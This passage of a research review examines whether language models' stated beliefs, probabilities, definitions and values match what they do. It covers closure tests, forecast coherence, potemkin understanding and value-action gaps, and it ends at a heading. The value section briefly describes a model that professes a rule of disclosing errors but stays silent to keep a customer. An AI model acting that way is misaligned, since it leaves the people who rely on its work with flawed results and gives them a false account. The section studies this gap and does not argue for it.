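In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) measured something close to a closure rate. They collected 2,612 rules about animals and plants, of which 1,836 were implications such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and the rest were exclusions such as "if X is a dog, X is not a bird". They applied the rules to 85 kinds of animal and plant and put the resulting sentences to Macaw, a question-answering model. When Macaw accepted the "if" part of a rule, its answer on the other part agreed with the rule 72.5% of the time.

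That figure is weak evidence of inference. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. The false ones included "a poodle is a bathroom". A model that answered yes to everything would satisfy every implication and break every exclusion, so it would comply with 1,836 of the 2,612 rules, or 70%. The comparison is rough, because some rules apply to more animals than others, but it leaves little of the figure for inference to explain. Kassner and colleagues also took the rules as given and did not test whether Macaw accepted them, so some failures may be cases where it rejected the rule.

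To fix this, they stored Macaw's answers outside the model and used a separate program, a constraint solver, to reverse the answers that clashed most with the others. This raised consistency to 96.0%, and accuracy rose from 69.3 to 85.8 on a score that penalises both missed truths and accepted falsehoods. The solver also made mistakes. Because rats catch mice and have tails, it reversed Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Macaw itself had not changed, so the consistency was a property of the combined system.

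Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tried to put the consequences into the model's weights. Their method has three steps:

1. The model takes a starting statement and writes others that follow from it or contradict it.
2. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a procedure selects the most probable set of verdicts that contains no inconsistency.
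3. Fine-tuning then trains the model on the statements judged true. For fact-checking, it also trains the model to label the others false.

The second step can overturn what the model first accepted. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" and 0.1 to a consequence, "Japan has had no emperor since 1912". Multiplying the probabilities for each pair of verdicts gives:

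| Starting statement | Consequence | Score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | No |
| False | False | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Yes |
| True | True | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | Yes |
| False | True | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | Yes |

In the highest-scoring option, the model accepts the statement but rejects its consequence, which is a failure of closure. The procedure rules this out and chooses the option with the next-highest score, so the model drops the claim about Meiji.

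Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. Before training, the model judged both claims true in 34.4% of pairs. After training, it did so in 12.0% to 20.4% of pairs, depending on the variant. The share of pairs in which it judged both claims correctly rose from 36.8% to as much as 49.6%, so it had not merely learned to reject more claims.

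It is unclear how much of this came from deduction. Training only on the starting statements, without implications or contradictions, reduced the share of contradictory pairs to 20.4%, close to the full method's 19.2%. Training on contradictions alone reduced it most, to 12.0%. Learning to reject incompatible claims seems to have mattered more here than learning to accept consequences. The implications were more useful for new information. When the researchers taught the model ten invented facts, its accuracy on questions about their consequences was 0.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% with the best variant. With 1,000 facts, however, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. The method also covers only one layer of consequences, so it approximates closure at best.

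*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) builds the rules into the training objective instead. If the rule is that flowers are mortal, the objective penalises a model for giving a high probability to "a daffodil is a flower" and a low one to "a daffodil is mortal".

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, extended these tests to claims built with "not", "and" and "or". They drew the claims from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, and checked whether a model's verdict on a compound claim agreed with its verdicts on the parts. Widely used models did poorly on complex claims, and the researchers tried to correct this by fine-tuning. A tendency to say yes, like Macaw's, may be partly why the models did poorly. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*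 (2025), a survey, describes the same tendency in a much larger model, Llama-2 70B, which answered "yes" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not one.

### Do stated probabilities fit together?

Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers avoids having to decide when a model counts as accepting a claim. Each logical relation between claims becomes a rule about their probabilities. If *p* implies *q*, for instance, the probability of *q* must be at least that of *p*. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten such rules on questions about future events, whose answers the model cannot have memorised. They took the questions from prediction markets and news articles, used GPT-4o to write logically linked versions, and asked for each forecast separately.

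They scored each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. They counted a failure when the violation was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. Their formula gives more weight to the same ten-point error in the total when the forecasts are near certainty, so giving 0.89 to an event and 0.01 to its opposite is more than five times as bad.

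These are the failure rates for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024:

| Check | Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Negation | P(*p*) + P(not-*p*) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Consequence | If *p* implies *q*, P(*p*) ≤ P(*q*) | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | P(*p*) × P(*q* given *p*) = P(*p* and *q*) | 41% | 66% |

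The consequence rule is easier to satisfy than the negation rule, so o1-mini's better result on consequences doesn't show that it handles them better. Negation requires two numbers to match, whereas consequence requires only that they come in the right order, which two unrelated numbers do about half the time. The paraphrase row is a better baseline for negation, because Paleka and colleagues score the two in the same way. o1-mini broke the negation rule about as often as it gave clearly different probabilities for two wordings of one question. Its negation errors may therefore mostly reflect the instability that paraphrase tests detect.

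The researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy the negation rule. This reduced violations of that rule, but they found no reliable improvement on other rules or in accuracy. A forecaster can pass both the paraphrase and negation checks without any knowledge of the questions by always answering 50%. Training on outcomes may work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that rewarding good forecasts through reinforcement learning also reduced violations on the same benchmark.

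A test's result can depend on how much error it tolerates. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate the probabilities that a model's activations assign to statements, then checked whether those probabilities satisfied four inequalities to within one part in a hundred million. For every combination of model and subject, they satisfied all four in at most 0.206% of cases. Because the tolerance was so small, this figure mainly shows that the probabilities are not exact.

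Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of the error instead. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when a set of stated probabilities is incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, the last 60 daily returns of a stock. They asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the combined range. Spreading bets evenly over the three forecasts guarantees a profit of a third of the difference, about 0.011 per unit staked.

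The forecasts can be made coherent by moving each probability by at most this guaranteed profit, and no smaller limit would be enough. The profit averaged 0.002 (0.2 percentage points) for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.199 (about 20 points) for Mistral Small 3.2. Chance variation explains little of the error in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The error grew severalfold when the person asking mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%, although a model that adjusted all its forecasts sensibly to that remark would have stayed coherent.

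The results also depend on how the probability is obtained from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from adding up to one. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the average deviation was 0.293 when the probability was taken from the first word of the answer, and 0.122 when the model stated it as a number. For Jev, a model that returns a probability with each decision, the average deviation was 0.064. Jev still rated single statements as too likely, so its probabilities for three outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur, added up to 1.14.

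### Premises in the prompt and premises in the weights

In all these failures, the model had to recall the claims itself. It often succeeds when the prompt includes the relevant facts. Akyürek and colleagues note that a model unable to say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may answer correctly when the prompt gives his birth and death years.

The model can also supply the missing premise itself. When Kassner and colleagues asked Macaw whether a swallow has gills, it answered yes. It answered no when they preceded the question with its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Adding three relevant earlier answers about the same animal raised consistency from 72.5% to 81.0%. Adding three random ones left consistency at 72.3%, although it improved accuracy. In both cases Macaw would have stated all the premises if asked, but it used them only when the relevant ones were in the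 prompt. It also used false premises. When the prompt included its mistaken answer that a poodle is not a mammal, it stopped accepting that a poodle is a dog.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar effect for probabilities. When they put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding alone would cause. Pairing each event with its opposite also reduced incoherence, but pairing events with a looser logical relation increased it. The model could evidently follow the rules of probability when it saw which numbers had to agree. This doesn't show that a coherent set of probabilities lay behind its separate answers, because it could have adjusted the numbers to fit one another as it wrote them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) makes the same distinction, using questions in separate conversations to test whether a single probability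 distribution could represent all of a model's answers, and questions in one chat to test only whether the model stays coherent within that chat.

If a model draws a conclusion when the premises are in the prompt, it can perform the inference. A low closure rate for the same premises in separate conversations then means that the model did not perform the inference when nothing prompted it to. Derivation tasks are meant to find this dissociation between accepting claims and using them. If the model fails even with the premises in the prompt, the problem is in the inference itself or in how the model reads the sentences.

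### Does written reasoning reveal knowledge or produce it?

A chain of thought lets a model add premises to its own prompt before it answers. Asked whether swallows have gills, it might first write that swallows are birds and that birds breathe with lungs. If it then answers correctly, it must have been able to retrieve the premises from its weights, but it may not have held the conclusion in any form until it wrote the steps.

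Questions that need no inference help to separate recall from derivation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) asked leading models for single facts, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, with and without reasoning before the answer. Between 10% and 20% of the facts were accessible only with reasoning. For Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. The study concludes that this is mainly because reasoning helps the model find a fact it has already stored. It also considered two other explanations: the model derives the fact from others, or reasoning makes its answers more varied, so that one of several attempts is more likely to be right.

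*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways this could happen. Writing related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. The extra words also give the network more computation before it answers, which helps regardless of what the words mean. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that the written steps led to the answer. Models don't always make full use of either effect. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points, although it is already a reasoning model.

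These experiments concern facts that the training text probably stated. If no text stated an entailed claim, the model has no stored answer, and if it reaches the claim only by writing out the steps, it has derived it on the spot. In Levesque's terms, the claim was implicit and the reasoning made it explicit, but only for that conversation. The model's weights don't change, so it must derive the claim again next time. Deductive closure training is meant to make such conclusions permanent. In ordinary use, a model's closure rate without a chain of thought indicates how many consequences it has readily available, and its rate with one indicates how many it can work out.

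o1-mini's failure rates show that written reasoning does not guarantee coherence across conversations. The model may reason carefully in one session about whether an event will happen and in another about whether it will not, without considering in either that the two probabilities must add up to one.

### Deduction in people

People also miss conclusions that follow logically and draw some that don't. In an example from *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), the first statement is that a bridge might be closed because of high winds, and the second is that it might not be. In standard logic the second does not follow from the first, because something that is certain to happen also "might" happen. In conversation, though, people normally take "the bridge might be closed" to mean that it might also be open. A reasoning version of Qwen3 went back and forth between the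 two readings and answered that the second statement follows, which is wrong in standard logic but acceptable to many ordinary speakers.

*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) tests both people and models on questions that invite similar mistakes. In one question, the premises are that Jane is possibly watching a show or John is possibly reading a book, and that Jane is possibly watching a show. The question is whether it must be impossible that John is reading. The correct answer is no, but a reader who takes "or" to mean "one or the other but not both" will say yes. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that logic and everyday inference differ systematically in such ways, so a fact-checker that relies on logic alone will miss claims that are valid but misleading. A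 derivation test should therefore avoid words like "might" and "or" unless it is testing them, or it will count normal understanding as a failure of deduction.

Comparisons with people also depend on whether the premises are supplied with the question. Someone answering a logic question usually has both premises on the page, like a model that has them in its prompt. To match a closure test run in separate conversations, a researcher would ask a person on Monday whether swallows are birds, on Wednesday whether birds have wings, and on Friday whether swallows have wings.

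## Explaining a concept and applying it

A concept such as "haiku" works like a rule that sorts every actual or possible poem into haikus and other poems. When a model defines a haiku as three lines of five, seven and five syllables, it makes a claim about the rule. To use the rule, it has to recognise a haiku, write one or supply a missing line. The same test works for strategies and diagnoses, because a model can state one correctly and then fail to act on it.

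### Keystones and potemkins

Doing well on a few dozen exam questions shows that a student understands a subject, even if there are thousands of possible questions, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, and one question about that line will reveal it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, made this idea precise and asked whether exams designed for people can test language models in the same way.

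They start from all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that marks each string as valid or invalid. Call the correct interpretation *c*, and let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings *S* with this property:

if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

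A person who gets the whole keystone right therefore understands the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets the whole keystone right but its interpretation differs from *c*. Each string it gets wrong is a *potemkin*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that looked like real settlements.

Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: 5-7-5, 5-8-5, or any poem of three lines. Asking for the syllable count distinguishes all three, so that one question is a keystone. A model might answer "5-7-5" but still accept a 5-6-5 poem whenever the poem mentions cherry blossom. A test designed for people would miss this error because no person makes it. In a real case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered correctly that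 it didn't.

### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. For each concept, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct, or 211 of 224. They then set three kinds of task:

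- *Classifying.* The model decides whether an example is an instance of the concept. In literature and game theory, each concept had five true and five false examples. For the biases, the examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each writer showed the bias.
- *Generating.* The model writes an example that also meets some constraints. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity", or invent a game in which no two payoffs are equal.
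- *Editing.* The model changes an example so that it does or does not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku or adding a line to a Reddit post that removes a bias.

The *potemkin rate* covers only concepts that the model defined correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. For generating and editing, this is simply the share of failures. For classifying, the researchers doubled the share of failures so that tossing a coin would score 1:

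classification score = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A score of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. This was the lowest failure rate of the three tasks, although the published figures make classifying look the hardest.

Some failures may have little to do with understanding the concept. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory. One of these tasks asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, which takes patient searching even for someone who knows the term. Each model attempted only nine such tasks, so a single failure moves its rate by 11 points. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, so the average for editing is a weak measure of performance on poems or biases.

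### Does a model agree with its own examples?

A model that misapplies a concept may apply the same wrong idea every time or different ideas on different occasions. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model judged whether each text it had written was an instance of the concept. The *incoherence* score is twice the share of cases in which this judgement contradicted what the model had been asked to write. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64, which correspond to contradictions in 1.5% and 32% of cases.

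The test is easy to run because it needs no answer key, but without one it can't detect mistakes that a model makes consistently. For example, a model that wrote 5-8-5 haikus and judged them all correct would get a perfect score.

The researchers also built an automated test that works for any subject:

1. The model answers an exam question from the benchmark MMLU. If the answer is right, the test continues.
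2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them.
3. It rewrites each answer to contain a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it grades the original and the altered answers.

The score is again twice the share of grades that differ from what they should be. It averaged 0.62, meaning 31% of grades differed. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and both count as misunderstanding. If it approves a wrong answer, it has also misunderstood something, but the score doesn't count this. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers, but then rejected its answer.

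The argument holds only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. But the model was instructed to approve an answer only if all the reasoning was correct, so an arithmetic error could also cause a rejection. A model that never detected the planted errors would get half the grades wrong and score 1. Llama-3.3, Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL scored close to that, at 0.82 to 0.86, and may just be poor at detecting small changes. The doubling is also a problem, because 0.62 cannot be a lower bound on a share measured at 0.31.

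The table gives the results for each model with the doubling removed. A dash means that the model did not take the test.

| Model | Fails to classify | Fails to generate | Fails to edit | Contradicts its own examples | Misgrades its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% | 19% |
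| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 1.5% | 33% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherent concepts as well as incorrect ones. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude-3.5, which contradicted 44% and 52% of their own examples in game theory. It fits DeepSeek-R1 poorly, because R1 misclassified nearly a quarter of the researchers' examples but contradicted only 2% of its own. R1 may have had stable misconceptions, or the researchers' examples may have been harder than its own.

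### How much do the potemkin rates prove?

People can also define concepts that they cannot apply. A student can memorise the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and still be unable to find one in a table of payoffs. If this is common, a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands a concept either, and a model that defines a concept but misapplies it is making a mistake that people often make.

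Mancoridis and colleagues can answer part of this objection. They simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether models that passed could answer ten more questions. The larger keystones improved the results only modestly, so the gap does not depend on using a single definition as the entry test. But getting all ten questions right is a demanding standard, since someone who gets each one right 95% of the time will meet it only 60% of the time.

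The researchers say less about how people would perform, because they did not give the tasks to people. They judged informally that the tasks were not too hard and printed examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. Selected examples cannot show how often people make other errors. The Reddit posts are especially worrying, because it is often debatable whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism", the habit of assuming that others act from selfish motives. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the majority of the psychologists on 41% of these judgements but misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples. We cannot tell how many of R1's answers were mistakes without knowing how often another psychologist would disagree with that majority.

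Another weakness, similar to the missing control in a closure test, is that only 13 of the 224 definitions were incorrect. That is too few for a useful test of whether a correct definition predicts correct use, which requires comparing concepts that a model defines correctly with concepts that it defines incorrectly.

The data do support the narrower claim that these models often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly, which needs no human baseline. The broader claim, that exams designed for people are invalid for models, depends on how people who pass the exams would do on the same tasks. The rates also come from models from 2024 and early 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Experiments on newer models have used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with these rates.

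### Giving an answer and checking it

The incoherence test adapts a method from *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked a model a *generator* question, which requests an answer, and a *validator* question, which requests a check of that answer. They then measured how often the two responses agreed. In September 2023, for example, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

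A model that approved everything would score as perfectly consistent, so the researchers randomized the tasks. In some, they asked the model at random for either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer, and the validator had to identify which it was. In others, the validator chose between two options in random order. Guessing therefore gives a consistency of 50%.

GPT-4's consistency averaged 75.8% but varied widely by task. It was consistent on 95.3% of general-knowledge questions and on 62.0% of puzzles that asked it to change one number in an equation to reach a new total. When it had to write as a persona whose views clashed with the assigned topic and then identify that persona, its consistency was 52.0%, about the level of guessing. GPT-3.5 averaged slightly higher, at 79.1%.

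Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B, an open model, on its own output, keeping only the cases where its answer and its check agreed. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%. Across the six tasks, the quality of its answers improved by 16% and the accuracy of its checks by 6.3%, although they supplied no correct answers. BERT-base, by contrast, had lost most of its accuracy when researchers trained it only to give matching answers. Li and colleagues suggest that an answer is more likely to be right when the model also approves it, so keeping only the cases that agree produces better training examples.

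A yes-or-no check ignores how a model ranks the alternatives. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore require the scores a model gives all the candidate answers as a generator to correlate with the scores it gives them as a validator. By this stricter measure, they found a large gap between the two roles in question answering, word meaning and next-word prediction. Training on rankings narrowed the gap by 31.8% on average. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) also tests whether a model can recognise that an answer and its explanation are both correct.

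In *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025), a model explains a concept, writes multiple-choice questions from the explanation, and later answers them without seeing the explanation. The researchers took 20 concepts from each of the 14 categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and paraphrased every question three times. Five models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, scored lower on these questions than on MMLU-Pro, which the researchers interpret as a gap between explaining and understanding.

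The models' answers were fairly stable across paraphrases. The stability score is 1 − (number of different answers − 1) ÷ (number of versions). With four versions, the score can't fall below 0.25, although the paper gives the minimum as 0. Gemini-1.5-Pro averaged 0.85, or 1.6 different answers per question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.97, or about 1.1.

The lower accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model also wrote the questions and the answer key. If it explained a concept badly, or wrote a question with two defensible answers, a sensible answer could count as wrong. The scores have a correlation of 0.361 with those on MMLU-Pro, which accounts for about 13% of the variation, although the abstract says they correlate "strongly". The test may help find topics on which a model contradicts itself, but it is a weak substitute for an independent exam.

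A model that can write a correct definition may also approve a faulty one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models detect altered definitions. All the tested models missed the problem in the same 69 altered definitions, 62 of which had a structural change, such as a missing condition. For example, one definition described a standby element that takes over after a failure "in a primary element", and the altered version omitted the quoted words. The study suggests that models have enough knowledge to fill in the missing condition themselves, and so miss its absence. In other cases, a model identified the flaw in the definition in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway.

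### From a correct strategy to a wrong action

Experimenters can measure such lapses step by step in games, because they can calculate the right move. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a *multi-armed bandit*, a game where a player repeatedly chooses one of several buttons to press. Each button gives a random reward that varies around its own average, which the player doesn't know. The player tries to collect as much as possible in 50 presses, and a good player has to try every button before settling on one.

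A standard strategy, called *upper confidence bound* (UCB), gives each button a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses it more often. In the paper's worked examples, the bonus after *n* presses is √(1/*n*). Buttons that the player hasn't tried come first. One example looks like this after three presses:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Score |
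|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Red | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Blue | 1 | −1.91 | −0.91 |
| Yellow | 0 | – | Try first |
| Orange | 0 | – | Try first |

UCB presses yellow next. A *greedy* player presses green, the best button so far, and may never discover that yellow pays more.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the UCB strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in its calculations 87% of the time. Even then, it made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the right one in only 21%. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.) In the closure tests, models failed to use premises that were missing from the prompt, but here the model had just written the conclusion itself. The instructions asked only for the highest reward, so there was also no conflict of motives, as there can be when a model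 professes a value and acts against it.

The model seems to fail mainly because it doesn't press untested buttons. When Schmied and colleagues forced it to try each button once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. They also trained smaller versions of Gemma2 by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for their results in the game. A bonus for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The paper reports this training only for the smaller versions, so it is unclear whether training would close the gap measured in the 27B model. Gemma2 dates from 2024, and the researchers recommend repeating the work on leading models.

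Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, tested two later models, GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model GPT-5-mini, on a classic problem in economics. In one version, two cafés in a seaside resort choose their locations and prices, and each tourist goes to the café where the price plus the cost of walking is lowest. In three of the questions, the model had to use market results to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs. GPT-5.2 judged separately whether each response identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly.

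With no special instructions, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 29.6% of responses and never applied it correctly. GPT-5-mini identified it in 37.0% and applied it correctly in 18.5%. Each percentage is based on only 27 responses, so GPT-5-mini identified the principle in 10 responses and applied it correctly in 5.

Singh also told the models to state their principles, then make predictions, and only then decide. GPT-5-mini's two rates became equal, at 25.9%, and Singh concludes that the gap had closed completely. But his table still lists a gap of 14.8%, probably because it counts individual responses with the right principle and the wrong execution. If so, the model identified the principle in seven responses and reached the right result in seven, but did both in only three. In four responses, it identified the principle and failed to apply it, and in another four it reached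 the right result without identifying the principle. The two rates can therefore be equal even when there is a dissociation in both directions. They also became equal partly because the number of correctly identified principles fell from ten to seven.

The same instructions raised GPT-5-mini's average score across all eight questions by 0.31 on a ten-point scale but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.40. Telling the models to commit to a framework before solving the problem had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-5-mini's score by 0.63 and raising GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.21. A measured gap between stating and applying a principle therefore depends on how the experimenter asks for the principle.

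#### Success with the wrong explanation

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes an experiment whose main finding is that a model can act correctly without a correct explanation. Chacón Sartori had Claude Opus 4.5 speed up programs by adjusting the compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions for the processor. In each round, the model read a few measurements, explained what was slowing the program down, and chose one of 12 changes. In another experiment, it chose among 24 changes to the training of a small image-recognition network. Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if the result improved, and an explanation as correct if the measurements changed as it implied.

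| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Network training | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model predicted that its changes would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. In the network experiment, the model correctly identified the training method as the cause of unstable results and chose a standard remedy, but the network's error on held-out images then rose by 52%.

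Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to how much the model could observe. Measurements of a network's training show directly what is going wrong, whereas a processor's counters give only indirect signs. He suggests that in the compiler task the model relied on general rules of thumb from its training, which often work for reasons the counters do not show.

The same lack of information affects the scoring, because a correct explanation can count as wrong if the change works through a mechanism the counters don't measure. The 41% may therefore understate how often the model was right, and Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 points. The two tasks also differed in the number of available changes and in how much established advice the model could have learned, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of observability. The 72% also depends on the set-up. When he varied how many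 earlier rounds the model could see, the average success rate peaked at 33.3%.

These explanations are about the processor or the network, so they don't show whether a model correctly reports how it reached its own choice. Extended reasoning reduced mismatches between explanation and result from 50% to 20%, but the standard mode still produced the largest gains in speed.

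## Professing a value and acting on it

Values are harder to test than moves in the button game, because acting on a value often means giving something up. A model may agree that people should admit their mistakes but keep quiet when an admission would lose a customer. It may also hold another value that favours keeping quiet, so acting against a professed value isn't always a failure to use it.

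Suppose a model accepts this rule: "If you find an error in work you have delivered, tell the people who rely on it." An experimenter can test the model in four ways.

| Test | Task | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm | Should people disclose errors in work they have delivered? | Yes |
| Restate | Explain the rule without the words "error" or "disclose". | If something you handed over turns out to be wrong, let those who depend on it know. |
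| Apply | You sent a charity its accounts last week. It now wants a chart of them. You notice that the accounts count one donation twice. | Send the chart and mention the donation. |
| Resolve a conflict | You know about the double counting only from a letter that another client showed you in confidence, and you cannot explain the correction without it. | Depends on which rule takes priority |

A model can affirm the rule by agreeing with whatever sounds decent. Restating it requires knowing what the rule says, but not recognising a case where it applies. In the charity example, nobody mentions errors or asks about them, so the model has to notice that the rule applies and then act on it. The last task also involves a rule about keeping confidences, and neither rule determines the answer, so a model could apply each one perfectly on its own and still have no settled view about which comes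 first. Affirming and restating therefore test whether a model accepts the rule, while the other two tasks test whether it can use it.

Applying a value can mean judging what is right or acting. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates the two by asking both "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?" about the same situation.

### Questionnaires and choices

Many studies compare a model's answers to a questionnaire with its choices in short scenarios. They often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which include security, achievement and benevolence. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 56 such values with 132 settings, such as work in India. For each combination, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that opposed it, for a total of 14,784 actions. The researchers asked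 seven models whether they agreed with each value in each setting and, in a separate task, had them pick one of the two actions.

The main score, F1, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These low scores leave out the majority of cases, those in which a model endorsed a value and chose the matching action. When all cases count, the models' statements matched their choices 81% to 86% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two unrelated sets of answers that each favoured the value 75% of the time would match in 62.5% of cases.

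The mismatches also went in different directions. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value but chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite in 903 of its 1,106, endorsing a value but choosing the action against it. Only this second pattern is a failure to act on a professed value. The action may also be a poor test of the value. In one mismatch, a model rejected "social power" at work in India but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Many people who dislike dominating others would do the same as managers.

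People show a similar gap. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values. Both groups then answered questions based on real Reddit requests for advice by choosing one of four actions, each expressing a different value. The correlation between a value's questionnaire score and how often its action was chosen was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Both figures are imprecise, because a correlation across only ten values has to exceed about 0.63 to differ reliably from zero.

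When asked which action expressed a named value, four of the models answered correctly 88.7% of the time, so confusion about the values probably explains little of the gap. Across five wordings, the questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for the choices. The average choices of the people and the models had a correlation of 0.99, although individual people differed widely. The correlation may be high because the choices depended largely on which action was good advice. For example, an action that expresses a love of excitement may be a bad answer to most questions about personal finance.

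### Stated and revealed preferences

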